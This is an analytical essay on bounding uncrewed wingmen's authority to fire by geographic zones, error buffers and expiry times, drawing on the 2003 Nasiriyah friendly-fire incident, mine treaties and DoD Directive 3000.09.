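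The corners of a zone do not fully determine where its sides run, because there is more than one way to draw a "straight" line between two points on a curved Earth. In another NASA study, *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges*, Neeley and Narkawicz (2017) compared the shortest path over the Earth's surface with straight lines drawn on flat maps. For the projection that NASA's geofences use, they proved that the two lines are less than a metre apart if the corners are within 30 nautical miles of the map's centre.

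That proof treats the Earth as a perfect sphere. For the slightly flattened shape that GPS uses, Neeley and Narkawicz calculated a largest gap of about 2.3 metres at the same distance, but they used random samples, so the true maximum could be larger. The crudest method, which treats latitude and longitude as a flat grid, misplaced the middle of a 25-mile side by up to about 85 metres. Neeley and Narkawicz suggest keeping sides to 15 nautical miles or less. A planner could bring a square with 30-mile sides within that limit by adding a corner halfway along each side.

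Even 85 metres is small next to the error of an inertial system that has drifted for most of an hour. The proofs are still useful because they rule out a rare failure that could misplace a target by miles, but the routine errors they cover most completely are the smallest ones.

### An error budget and a buffer

Engineers combine separate errors in an error budget. If a hypothetical uncrewed wingman's inertial system drifts 0.8 nautical miles an hour, 45 minutes without satellite signals produces a position error of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 nautical miles. A half-degree bearing error in its radar displaces a target 40 miles away by 0.35 miles.

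Two unrelated errors rarely point the same way at full strength, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.6² + 0.35²) = √0.4825 ≈ 0.7 nautical miles.

A commander could forbid shots at targets in a buffer 2.1 miles wide, three times that figure, inside every side of the zone. A zone of 30 by 30 miles would shrink to 25.8 by 25.8, leaving 74 per cent of its area.

The margin is three times the error because larger errors should be rare. Suppose that half of all errors are smaller than 0.7 miles and that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The chance that an error exceeds a given multiple of 0.7 miles is then one half raised to the square of that multiple. At three times, or 2.1 miles, the chance is one half to the ninth power, or 1 in 512. The chance of placing a target that far from an edge on the wrong side of it is lower still,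 since many errors point along the edge or away from it.

| Buffer (nautical miles) | Chance that the error is larger | Area left in a 30 × 30 zone | Area left in a 15 × 15 zone | Area left in a 5 × 5 zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 2 | 91% | 82% | 52% |
| 1.4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 66% | 19% |
| 2.1 | 1 in 512 | 74% | 52% | 3% |

For the large zone, the last step up is worthwhile because it makes an excessive error 32 times rarer while giving up 8 per cent of the area. For a zone of 5 by 5 miles, about the size of a kill box keypad at the equator, it leaves almost no area. A jammed aircraft may therefore be unable to use small zones, even though they seem the more cautious choice.

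The buffer also has to grow while the aircraft can't receive satellite navigation signals. With the same inputs, the usable share of the large zone falls from 86 per cent at the moment of jamming to 56 per cent after an hour and a half and about 27 per cent after three hours. A buffer fixed at take-off would be too wide at first and too narrow later, but software could recalculate it every second. The buffer around a no-fire area must extend outwards rather than inwards, so each protected place removes more of the zone as the drift grows.

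Measurement error widens the margin needed in case a target turns and runs for the boundary. Adding 2.1 miles to the 8-mile margin for a 60-second missile flight shrinks the core of the large zone from 196 square nautical miles to 96, about a tenth of the zone. A 2.1-mile buffer along only one side would keep 93 per cent of the zone's area.

The budget is least reliable where it assumes that errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve. The same gyroscopes supply both the aircraft's position and the heading from which it works out bearings, so one faulty gyroscope could worsen both errors. If the errors added up directly, the total would be 0.95 miles, and a buffer three times that size would leave 66 per cent of the zone. Gross failures do not follow the curve. The Maverick in 1991 hit a vehicle 3.2 nautical miles from the intended target, farther than the 2.1-mile buffer in this example.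 On the example's bell curve, an error that large would happen about once in three million shots.

### A gap between adjoining zones

Adjacent zones need a gap between them. Suppose an uncrewed wingman's zone meets a missile battery's zone along a single line, and an intruder flies exactly along it. Each system will plot the intruder on its own side about half the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will treat the intruder as theirs about a quarter of the time, and the battery may fire a missile into airspace where the wingman is manoeuvring. About another quarter of the time, each will leave the intruder to the other.

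Buffers on both sides of the line prevent the double claim. A battery's crew has surveyed its position, so its buffer needs to allow only for bearing error. The same half-degree error is 0.35 miles at 40 miles, and three times that is about 1.05 miles. Adding the wingman's 2.1 miles makes a strip about 3.2 miles wide. A jet crossing the strip at 300 metres a second would be through in about 20 seconds, but one that turned to follow a 30-mile strip could stay in it for three minutes.

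The commander therefore has to make someone responsible for the strip. A controller could approve each shot there, or a crewed fighter could cover it. Otherwise, a pilot who worked out where the strip ran could use it as a safe route between two defences. The strip should limit only what software may do without asking a person.

### Nasiriyah, 23 March 2003

On the fourth day of the invasion of Iraq, a Marine battalion set out to seize two bridges on the eastern side of Nasiriyah, a city on the Euphrates. Marine Corps University's *An-Nasiriyah*, an official history that draws on US Central Command's investigation, describes how the battalion's Company C raced through the city and crossed the northern bridge, over the Saddam Canal. At about 1 p.m. its captain radioed the battalion commander that the bridge was secure, but then contact failed again. Company B, still fighting through the streets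 to the south, had not heard the message, and its commander and its forward air controller, the officer who directed air strikes, continued to believe that no Marines were ahead of them.

Company B was under heavy fire from north of the canal, and the controller called for any aircraft available. Two A-10s answered and found vehicles beyond the bridge. When the controller asked, the company commander confirmed that Company B was still the leading unit. The controller could not see the jets or their targets, so he and the pilots used smoke from a burning vehicle as a reference point. Neither they nor the commander knew that the vehicle belonged to Company C.

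The controller then cleared the jets to attack anything north of the canal. A standing order required the battalion commander's approval for this type of control, in which the controller sees neither the aircraft nor the target. The controller expected that reaching the commander would take a very long time, if it was possible at all, and later explained, "I felt that if I did not act, Marines would die."

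According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details 'Friendly Fire' Casualties in Deadly Battle*, the attacks lasted 15 minutes. The jets dropped three bombs and made repeated passes with their guns. When four vehicles carrying casualties drove back south across the bridge, the jets destroyed two of them with Maverick missiles. The controller had also approved this, because of intelligence reports that an Iraqi armoured column was heading south.

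Eighteen Marines died in the day's fighting there. The investigators attributed eight deaths to enemy fire but could not establish what had killed the other ten, because Iraqi and American fire had struck the same places. At least eight Marines who were present testified that they saw comrades hit during an A-10 attack. Nobody preserved the jets' gun-camera tapes, and the head of Central Command wrote that their loss had hampered the inquiry (Associated Press' *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* (2004)).

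By clearing the jets to attack anything north of the canal, the controller in effect opened a zone bounded by the canal. The boundary error was the belief that only Iraqis were north of it. The accounts do not describe any navigation error by the pilots, and the vehicles north of the bridge were where the pilots reported them. Everyone could see the canal, so datums and old coordinates played no part. A firing rule that tested position would have correctly placed Company C inside the zone.

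The pilots were working from a visible canal, so a buffer sized for measurement error would have been narrow and would not have protected a company spread over at least a kilometre of road. A two-mile strip along the canal would have protected the company, but only because it happened to have stopped close to the bridge. The strip would also have protected the nearby Iraqis who were firing on the Marines, and they were the reason for opening the zone.

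Central Command's investigators named the breach of the standing order as the direct cause. According to the summary in the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), they also cited poor communications and a plan that changed during the battle, and judged that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. The finding about the order is sound as far as it goes, because the order required the controller to consult the battalion commander, who knew that Company C was north of the canal and was the one person in the chain who could have corrected him.

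The controller halted the attack at one point, when he thought he saw American vehicles, and asked the company commander again which unit was in the lead. But the commander depended on the same broken communications, so asking him again added nothing. A staff that opens a zone for an uncrewed aircraft could make the same mistake by checking one display against another that uses the same data source. A useful check needs a report from someone who would know if friendly forces were there, and silence from a unit with a broken radio should not count as such a report.

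The pilots' judgment did not save the Marines either. Heavy anti-aircraft fire kept the A-10s high, and the pilots did not recognise the distinctive shape of the Marines' amphibious vehicles. The Marines fired red flares to signal a cease-fire, but according to the history, a pilot could easily have mistaken them for tracer rounds. Good image-recognition software might have identified the vehicles, though a lower threshold for classifying objects north of the line as hostile would have made it less likely to do so.

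A lieutenant in Company C found a radio with a ten-foot antenna and told the battalion that American aircraft were hitting his men. Word reached the controller, who called off the jets, and the attacks stopped within a few minutes. An uncrewed aircraft with a jammed link would not have received the order to stop.

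## How long delegated authority should last

If an uncrewed aircraft cannot receive an order to stop, something on board has to end its authority to fire, and the simplest device is a clock. Expiry is when delegated authority ends unless a person renews it. It protects against stale authority, which is still formally valid although the facts on which the commander granted it have changed. If expiry comes too late, the aircraft may fire based on outdated information, and if it comes too early, the aircraft loses its ability to fight for no good reason.

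### The zone, the permission to launch and the missile in flight

A zone closes at the time in the airspace control order, and after that controllers may send tankers or airliners through the block. Before then, the commander can end an uncrewed wingman's permission to launch without changing the zone for anyone else. Neither the zone's closing nor the end of that permission affects a missile already in flight. Lipton (2023) reported in the New York Times that operators generally cannot recall a homing missile such as the AIM-120 after launch.

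An uncrewed aircraft's permission to fire has to end at least one missile flight before the engagement zone closes. The safe figure for that flight is the longest time the missile can stay dangerous. This may be longer than the flight time the software predicts, because a target that turns away lengthens the chase. If an AIM-120 stayed dangerous for 90 seconds and the zone closed at 12:00, the last launch would have to come by 11:58:30.

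For other weapons the cut-off is much earlier. National Academies' *Weapons*, an appendix to a study of naval networks, gives flight times of tens of seconds to several minutes for most homing weapons and up to about two hours for the Tomahawk cruise missile. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives about four and a half minutes for HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars. He gives more than two and a half hours for the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a wide area until it finds a radar and dives on it.

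| Weapon | Longest flight | Last launch if all must be over by 12:00 | Distance a column covers meanwhile at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 (illustrative) | 1 minute | 11:59 | 0.3 km |
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 11:55:30 | 1.5 km |
| Tomahawk | about 2 hours | 10:00 | 40 km |
| Harpy | over 2.5 hours | before 9:30 | over 50 km |

An onboard clock is cheap, and an ordinary one drifts by only a second or so a day, which hardly matters for a time limit on authority to fire. Clock and software failures matter more. According to Scharre, eight F-22s on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line, because testing had not revealed how the software would react. A computer that restarts in flight may set its clock to a default date decades in the past. If the program checks only whether the stop time has passed, the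 aircraft would then keep its authority to fire for the rest of the flight. If the program also checks whether the start time has arrived, it would end that authority at once.

Satellite navigation signals carry the time as well as the position, so an enemy who can counterfeit them may also be able to turn the clock back. The checker can guard against this by counting seconds from take-off on its own clock and ignoring any correction that would extend the aircraft's authority to fire.

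### Clocks, contact, shots and events

A fixed clock ends the authority at a set time whatever happens, even under jamming, and everyone on the friendly side can know in advance when the aircraft will stop firing. But the clock does not adjust to events after it is set, and an enemy may learn the timetable. The National Academies appendix cites reports from the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 1999 Kosovo campaign that each adversary knew the rhythm of the daily air tasking order and moved equipment a few hundred metres before the strikes were due. If every wingman's authority ended on the hour, enemy pilots would soon learn to attack just afterwards. Planners can avoid this by varying the times and keeping them secret.

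A second clock can start at the aircraft's last contact with a person. If the limit is 20 minutes and the link fails at 10:40, the authority ends at 11:00, even if the zone stays open until noon. This ties the authority to the age of the information behind it. An automatic signal from the controller's radio should not count as contact, because it shows only that the radio works. The clock should restart only when a person who has looked at current information renews the authority. Each renewal also needs a serial number and a code that an enemy cannot forge, so that a renewal recorded at 10:00 cannot be played back at 11:00.

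A limit on shots caps the damage an uncrewed aircraft can do, but not how long its authority to fire lasts. Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person can correct it. That depends on how long the correction takes, how fast the weapon engages, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. A wingman allowed two shots can make at most two mistakes, but if it hasn't fired after six hours, it still has both shots, and the situation may have changed completely. Scharre points out that identical aircraft share identical flaws. Forty wingmen with two shots each could fire 80 missiles on the same wrong classification, whereas forty human pilots would be unlikely to all make the same error.

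An event can end the authority more precisely than any of these limits, if information about it reaches the aircraft. For example, the aircraft's sensors might detect a friendly transponder reply from inside the zone. The software could then stop all firing there, not just at the aircraft that replied, because the reply would be evidence that the commander's belief about who was in the zone was no longer true. A ceasefire is harder to handle because the aircraft's sensors can't detect it.

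Ceasefires usually come with some notice, though. On 27 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced at about 9 p.m. Washington time that offensive operations against Iraq would stop at midnight. The Korean armistice of July 1953 took effect twelve hours after it was signed. In both cases, an aircraft with one hour's authority would have stopped in time without a recall, as long as the people renewing its authority heard the news and stopped renewing it. An aircraft with a full day's authority would have needed a recall.

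These limits work best together, with the authority ending when the first one is reached. A commander might set it to end at noon, 20 minutes after the last renewal, after two shots, or when a friendly aircraft's transponder replies from inside the zone. All four limits can work with the link down, although the last depends on a working transponder.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires engagements to stay within a timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions, but it sets no specific time limit.

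### A limit derived from the nearest friendly force

Authority to fire should expire before the facts that justify the zone can change. The most important of those facts is usually that nobody the commander wants to protect is in the zone, and a short calculation gives the time limit that follows from it.

Let *d* be the distance from the edge of the zone to the nearest protected party, which could be a friendly unit, an airliner or a relief convoy. Let *v* be its top speed and *m* a safety margin. After a time *t* the party can have come closer by at most *v* × *t*, so it is still at least *d* − *vt* away. To keep that distance no smaller than the margin, *t* can be at most (*d* − *m*)/*v*. The last missile must have finished its flight by then, so its flight time *f* comes off the total:

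launch time ≤ (*d* − *m*)/*v* − *f*

For example, a friendly ground column 15 kilometres from a kill box, with a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, would need at least 36 minutes to cover the 12 kilometres to the edge of a 3-kilometre margin around the box. If a missile takes one minute to reach its target, the last launch must come within 35 minutes. A friendly aircraft 40 nautical miles from an air combat zone could reach it in 5 minutes at 480 knots. With no margin and the same missile flight time, that leaves 4 minutes for launches.

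| Nearest protected party (illustrative) | Distance | Top speed | Margin | Time to reach the margin | Last launch, one-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground column | 15 km | 20 km/h | 3 km | 36 min | 35 min |
| The same column on a good road | 15 km | 40 km/h | 3 km | 18 min | 17 min |
| Helicopter | 60 km | 240 km/h | 4 km | 14 min | 13 min |
| Jet | 40 nautical miles | 480 knots | none | 5 min | 4 min |
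| Jet | 248 nautical miles | 480 knots | none | 31 min | 30 min |

The last row shows why authority to fire is much harder to extend against air targets than against ground targets. To give a wingman authority to fire for half an hour, a commander relying on distance alone would have to know that no friendly or civilian jet was within about 250 nautical miles of the zone. Few wars have that much empty airspace, except perhaps deep over enemy territory or far out at sea.

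The time limit runs from when someone observed the column's position, not from when the commander signs the order. If the report is ten minutes old at signing, 26 of the 36 minutes remain. Distance also has to be measured from the edge of the outer area that a missile could reach, not from the edge of the zone. If the outer area around an air combat zone extended 30 nautical miles past the inner one, the jet 40 miles away would be 10 miles, or 75 seconds, from danger. A one-minute flight would then leave 15 seconds for a launch.

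Renewal extends the authority only if a new report puts the column farther away than the first calculation assumed. If the column has halted, a report nine minutes later still puts it at 15 kilometres, and the wingman gets a new 36 minutes. If the column has driven straight at the kill box at full speed, the report puts it at 12 kilometres and the wingman gets 27 minutes, so the authority ends at the time first calculated. Automatic renewal every few minutes without a new position report would defeat the purpose of the limit.

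In practice, a commander would probably base the time limit on the flight plan, because friendly aircraft do not fly at top speed towards a zone they have orders to avoid. If no friendly aircraft is due within an hour, authority for half an hour looks reasonable. But that limit depends on everyone keeping to the plan and knowing about the zone. The limit based on top speed needs neither assumption, only that the commander's staff know where the nearest friendly party is. At Nasiriyah they did not. Company C was already north of the canal, so its distance from the danger was zero and no time limit would have been short enough.

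Commanders can apply the same approach to other facts, with less certainty. At the error rates in the earlier kill box example (95 per cent of military trucks flagged, and 5 per cent of civilian ones), one flagged truck in twenty is civilian when half of the traffic is military. A commander who would not accept a worse ratio must end the authority before the military share falls below half. If that share falls steadily from 90 per cent to 10 per cent over six hours, it reaches half after three. The authority could therefore last three hours based on the traffic but only 36 minutes based on the column, so the 36-minute limit applies.

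The three-hour figure is much less certain than the 36-minute one. A column has a top speed that its own army knows, but nothing comparable limits how quickly people leave a town by road after shelling starts. When facts can change this unpredictably, a commander would do better to set a short time limit from experience and let software end the authority to fire sooner if the traffic changes.

### Mines that must become harmless

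International law has imposed time limits on weapons that act without a person since at least 1907. Hague Convention VIII of that year, in the text published by the US State Department, covers sea mines that explode on contact. An unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it no longer controls it, and an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The same article forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

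These rules cover most of the ways of ending authority described above. The time limit for an unanchored mine starts when control is lost, much as a wingman's would start at its last renewal. The rule for an anchored mine is triggered by an event the mine itself can detect, the loss of its mooring. The torpedo rule applies to a weapon already on its way. All three rules specify how the weapon must work, so none depends on a sailor sending a signal.

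The one-hour limit also makes sense because it restricts how far a mine can drift while it is still dangerous. In a two-knot current, a mine travels at most two nautical miles in an hour, so whoever laid it knows roughly how large an area will be dangerous and for how long. A mine that never became harmless could drift into a shipping lane weeks later.

The convention applied only if every country in a war was a party to it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that, partly for this reason, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, and that its text excludes most modern mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise without being touched. The article still finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

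Land mines are subject to stricter numerical limits. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty published by the United Nations mine action service (UNMAS), covers anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the maximum of 1,000 in 10,000 mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up would have to disable at least 990 of them within 120 days.

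The protocol assumes that expiry mechanisms sometimes fail and limits how often they may do so. The same approach should apply to a firing checker. Its back-up could be a simple timer, separate from the checker's computer, that cuts electrical power to the missile launchers. If the checker's clock and the timer each failed independently on one flight in a thousand, both would fail on one flight in a million.

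A 30-day limit suits a minefield, which stays in one place and can serve its purpose for weeks, but it would be far too long for a wingman. The protocol also allows mines without a self-destruct device, but only if soldiers fence and watch the area and clear the mines before leaving. It allows unfenced mines that throw fragments in one direction for up to 72 hours, if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians out. Human supervision and time limits therefore partly substitute for each other.

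For anti-vehicle mines and others that artillery or aircraft scatter, the protocol requires self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", plus a back-up that stops the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. A fuse cannot detect when that happens, so a designer still has to choose a number of days. States tried to agree on firmer rules in 2006, and a UNODA document on those talks lists "active life", meaning how long a mine stays dangerous, among the most controversial issues. A commander who wants a verifiable limit on an aircraft's authority to fire should avoid this kind of wording.

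The treaties differ on what should happen when a force loses control of its mines because of enemy action. Under the Hague rule, a drifting mine must become harmless whatever the cause. Amended Protocol II excuses an army from fencing, watching and clearing its mines if an enemy attack has driven it out of the area and made this impossible, so those mines may stay live and unguarded. The exception was made because this work requires soldiers on the ground, and a retreating army cannot provide them. It does not fit an aircraft well, because an onboard clock works just as well after the enemy has cut the link.

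### Loitering munitions and the anti-ship Tomahawk

Loitering munitions resemble an armed wingman more than mines do, because they fly and search. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Harpy-type munitions among the weapons with autonomous functions that militaries have fielded for decades. Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM to isolate the effect of time. Both home in on radar signals and can hit only one target. A crew fires HARM at a known or likely radar, and its short flight and narrow view give it little chance of finding the wrong one. A crew launching a Harpy knows only the general area where radars may be, and the munition then has hours to come across a friendly or civilian radar instead. Its operators may have no way to call it back.

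For a column with its own radars moving at 20 kilometres an hour, and a margin of 3 kilometres, the formula requires the column to be at least 4.5 kilometres from the target area when a HARM is launched and at least 53 kilometres away when a Harpy is launched. If the column is 15 kilometres away, launching a HARM is acceptable for about half an hour, but launching a Harpy is unacceptable from the start, even though the two seekers might be equally good at recognising a radar.

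The Harpy munition destroys itself if it reaches the end of its endurance without finding a radar, so its fuel sets a fixed time limit. Many newer munitions keep a link to an operator, who can call off the dive in its last seconds if a civilian appears. The operator's abort is a much better safeguard while the link works, but only self-destruction still works under jamming. An uncrewed wingman costs too much to destroy when its authority expires, but its software can stop firing and fly the aircraft home with its remaining missiles.

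Scharre sees a particular risk in weapons that can return from a mission. A Harpy can't, so launching one is already a decision to use force, and nobody sends one on a peacetime patrol. But a commander might well send a recoverable armed aircraft to patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it had standing permission to fire, its software could in effect start the war. Permission that expires after a few minutes limits that risk only if a person deliberately renews it each time. It is safer for the aircraft to take off with no authority to fire and receive it only when fighting has begun.

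The US Navy developed an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk in the late 1970s to strike targets that would move before the missile arrived. According to GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), the missile had a range of about 250 nautical miles, but tests and exercises in 1978 had shown that the Navy's ability to find, identify and target ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited, especially its ability to identify them.

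The U.S. Naval Institute's history magazine gives the missile's speed as three quarters of the speed of sound, or roughly 500 knots near the surface. A flight of 250 miles took about half an hour, and a warship at 30 knots could move 15 miles in that time. The targeting data were also old before launch, though Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog history that draws on the naval historian Norman Friedman, says that better computers and satellite links cut this delay from several hours to usually under an hour.

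With data an hour old at launch, the ship had an hour and a half to move and could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of its reported position. That is a circle of about 6,400 square nautical miles, compared with about 700 if the data were fresh. The area grows with the square of the elapsed time, so tripling that time means searching nine times as much sea, with correspondingly more merchant ships in it.

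The missile flew a search pattern to find its target, which used so much fuel that its useful range fell from 450 miles to 250. Designers also gave it a receiver to detect the radar signals of the intended kind of ship. In one simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles hit their intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and 61 hit no ship. Naval Gazing regards the overall share that hit enemy ships as respectable, though the share that hit the intended target was far below the Navy's goal of 90 per cent. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, which a commander fighting near busy shipping lanes could hardly accept.

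After the Cold War, the Navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land. Later Tomahawks carry a two-way data link, according to CSIS. Fox News' *Tomahawk cruise missile hits moving ship target* describes a test in which a missile received updated target information in flight. Such updates solve the problem of old data as long as they get through. If an enemy jams the link, the missile again has only an estimate of the ship's position, and the circle the ship could be in keeps growing.

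The National Academies appendix says that data used to attack an aircraft can be no more than seconds old, while the coordinates of a fixed building may serve for years. It adds that even a fixed target needs a current identification, and gives the example of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999 after the people who chose the target mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency.

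### Expiry while the link is jammed

Jamming is the main reason to delegate authority to fire. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center write that jamming and counterfeit navigation signals have made drones less effective in Ukraine since the summer of 2024, and they expect such defences to make full autonomy more urgent. Ending the aircraft's authority a set time after the last contact seems to undo the benefit of delegating it. An enemy who knew that the limit was 20 minutes could jam for 21 and then attack an escort that could no longer shoot.

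A 20-minute limit would let a wingman keep its authority to fire for that long after jamming begins, whereas the Air Force's present rule disarms it immediately. Air fights are short, so even a modest allowance covers an engagement already under way when the link fails. It would not cover a patrol of several hours under continuous jamming.

A renewal is also easier to send through jamming than the live exchange it replaces. Video of a target needs a fast link, but a renewal contains only a zone's version number, a new stop time and a code that proves who sent it, perhaps a few hundred bits in all. A nearby F-22 could send that in a narrow beam or in a brief burst between jamming pulses. The uncrewed wingman could also fly to where it can receive the renewal. At 480 knots it covers 40 nautical miles in five minutes, which might take it out of the worst of the jamming, although the F-22 would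 have no escort in the meantime.

A commander can also set different limits for different targets. Authority to fire on crewed aircraft could end after four minutes, while authority to fire on cruise missiles could last 30 minutes. The longer limit is reasonable only if tests have shown that the software rarely mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, as the Patriot system did in 2003.

These measures only partly answer the objection. For air targets, the formula often allows only a few minutes, and an enemy with a good jammer can keep jamming for longer than that. The commander then can't keep both the use of the escort's missiles and the assurance that no friendly aircraft has arrived.

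A commander may still decide that the longer authority is worth the risk, and can estimate that risk beforehand. Suppose six friendly aircraft an hour might stray into the zone without the wingman knowing, and its software wrongly matches one friendly aircraft in 200 to its target description. Extending the authority from 4 minutes to 34 would expose three more aircraft on average, raising the expected number of wrong shots by 3/200, or about one in 67. In a mass raid, the commander might accept that risk rather than leave an F-22 undefended. On a quiet patrol the extension would be a poor choice, because there would probably be no enemy to shoot at in the extra half-hour.

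The estimate is only as reliable as the figure of one in 200, which testers would have measured with a working link and in conditions that jamming may change. A commander who wants the longer authority also has to grant it before the link is lost, because nobody can extend it afterwards. The wingman would then have 34 minutes of authority on every flight that day, even those without jamming, unless the software reduced the limit to 4 minutes whenever the aircraft could still reach a person. The 4-minute limit does not hinder the force while the link works, because the operator can renew the authority every few minutes or approve each shot directly.

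## Rules that require limits of time and place

Giving an uncrewed wingman a zone and an expiry time would follow a principle already found in official texts. The Pentagon has required its autonomous weapons to work within a timeframe since 2012 and within a geographic area since 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, wants a treaty that imposes such limits on every state, and a UN expert group has drafted wording for them. None of these texts sets a maximum area or duration.

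### The Pentagon's directive in 2012 and 2023

The American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. It required testing, training and doctrine to ensure that an autonomous weapon would complete its engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do so had to end the engagement or seek further input from an operator. The January 2023 version keeps these requirements and adds that engagements must also stay within a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" consistent with those intentions.

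| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Timeframe consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions | The same |
| Place | No limit | Geographic area consistent with those intentions |
| Weapon cannot keep within the limits | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
| Standard for testing and training | "Ensure" that the weapon complies | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
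| Link to an uncrewed aircraft fails | Semi-autonomous weapons may not pick new targets | No separate rule |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when communications are jammed. An uncrewed wingman that requests input and gets no reply has sought input but has not obtained it, so the newer wording requires it to stop. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" loosens the requirement, but it is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how software will classify every aircraft it meets.

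The 2012 lost-link rule covered almost exactly the situation that makes it attractive to delegate the decision to fire. Its removal probably changes less than it seems to, because under the 2023 definitions an aircraft that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and senior officials must normally approve such a weapon. However, engineers could test an aircraft directly against the old rule, while the new arrangement depends on someone recognising the behaviour as an autonomous mode and sending the aircraft for review.

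### What the clause on time and area rules out

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concluded in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that under the new clause the department "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography".

That reading is sound, but it excludes very little because the limits are whatever the commander and operator intend. If a commander intended wingmen to attack enemy fighters anywhere in a theatre for a week, software that stayed within that theatre and that week would satisfy the clause, even though almost every fact behind the commander's decision could change in that time.

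The clause also applies to engagements, but the directive does not define when an engagement begins. If it begins when the wingman selects a target, a patrol could last eight hours provided each attack took only a minute or two. If it begins when the operator activates the weapon, the eight hours also count toward the time limit. The second reading fits the clause's purpose better, because a geographic limit on the attack alone would do little to control where the aircraft searched for targets.

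The clause mainly binds designers and testers, who must show that a weapon can keep within limits. It does not tell a commander to set narrow limits on a given day. Other paragraphs require commanders to use a weapon with appropriate care and consistently with its design, testing and approval. If the approval for an uncrewed wingman limited zones to 30 nautical miles on a side and authority to fire to 20 minutes, a commander who exceeded either limit would breach the directive. Numerical limits are therefore most effective in the approval of a particular aircraft, where officials can fit them to the missile's range and the expected traffic.

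The directive does not apply to mines, so the limits on how long mines may stay dangerous come from the treaties described earlier.

### Whether a zone-bound wingman would need senior approval

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, although its software may track them, time the shot and guide the missile. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of aircraft does not.

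By this test, the YFQ-44A's shot in July 2026 was semi-autonomous, because an operator ordered the attack on one track. A wingman would also be semi-autonomous if it lost its link and then attacked a flight of four fighters that an operator had already selected. But a wingman ordered to attack any enemy fighter that entered a zone before noon would be an autonomous weapon, because the order describes a type of target.

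Small, brief zones are harder to classify. Suppose a commander sees twelve bombers 200 miles away and draws a ten-minute box around them. The commander has particular aircraft in mind, and the box only marks where they are. The directive accepts similar reasoning for missiles that find their target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The larger the box and the longer it stays open, the more likely other aircraft are to enter it, and the weaker the comparison becomes. The directive leaves officials to decide when a box is too large or open too long for the comparison to hold.

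Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and argues for updating the existing definitions. For zones, the most useful update would be a test for when describing an area can no longer substitute for specifying particular targets.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Adding a zone-firing mode to wingmen already in production would count as modifying a non-autonomous weapon, which requires the same approvals. According to Scharre,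 the 2023 text makes clear that having an autonomous mode is enough to trigger review, so the Air Force could not avoid it by promising to leave the mode off.

The directive exempts some defensive weapons, and an uncrewed wingman might fit two of the exemptions. The first covers defending crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers, and the defending weapon can be elsewhere on the network. A wingman shooting down missiles aimed at its F-22 would be a clear example. The second covers defending deployed uncrewed vehicles, so a wingman could protect itself or another wingman. Both exemptions require an operator to supervise and allow attacks only on equipment, which Scharre reads as including aircraft.

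The requirement for supervision excludes the case in which delegation is most useful, when jamming has cut off the operator. The glossary defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the system fails, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. A wingman that went on choosing targets after jamming had cut off its operator would therefore be hard to describe as supervised. A two-shot limit and a four-minute clock would not give the operator the ability to intervene that the definition requires, even if they kept the damage acceptable while the link was down.

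| Order to the wingman | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this track | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack the four aircraft in this flight | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at the F-22 while an operator can intervene | Supervised defence of a crewed aircraft | No |
| Do the same after the link fails | Unsupervised autonomous | Yes |
| Attack any enemy fighter in this zone until noon | Autonomous | Yes |

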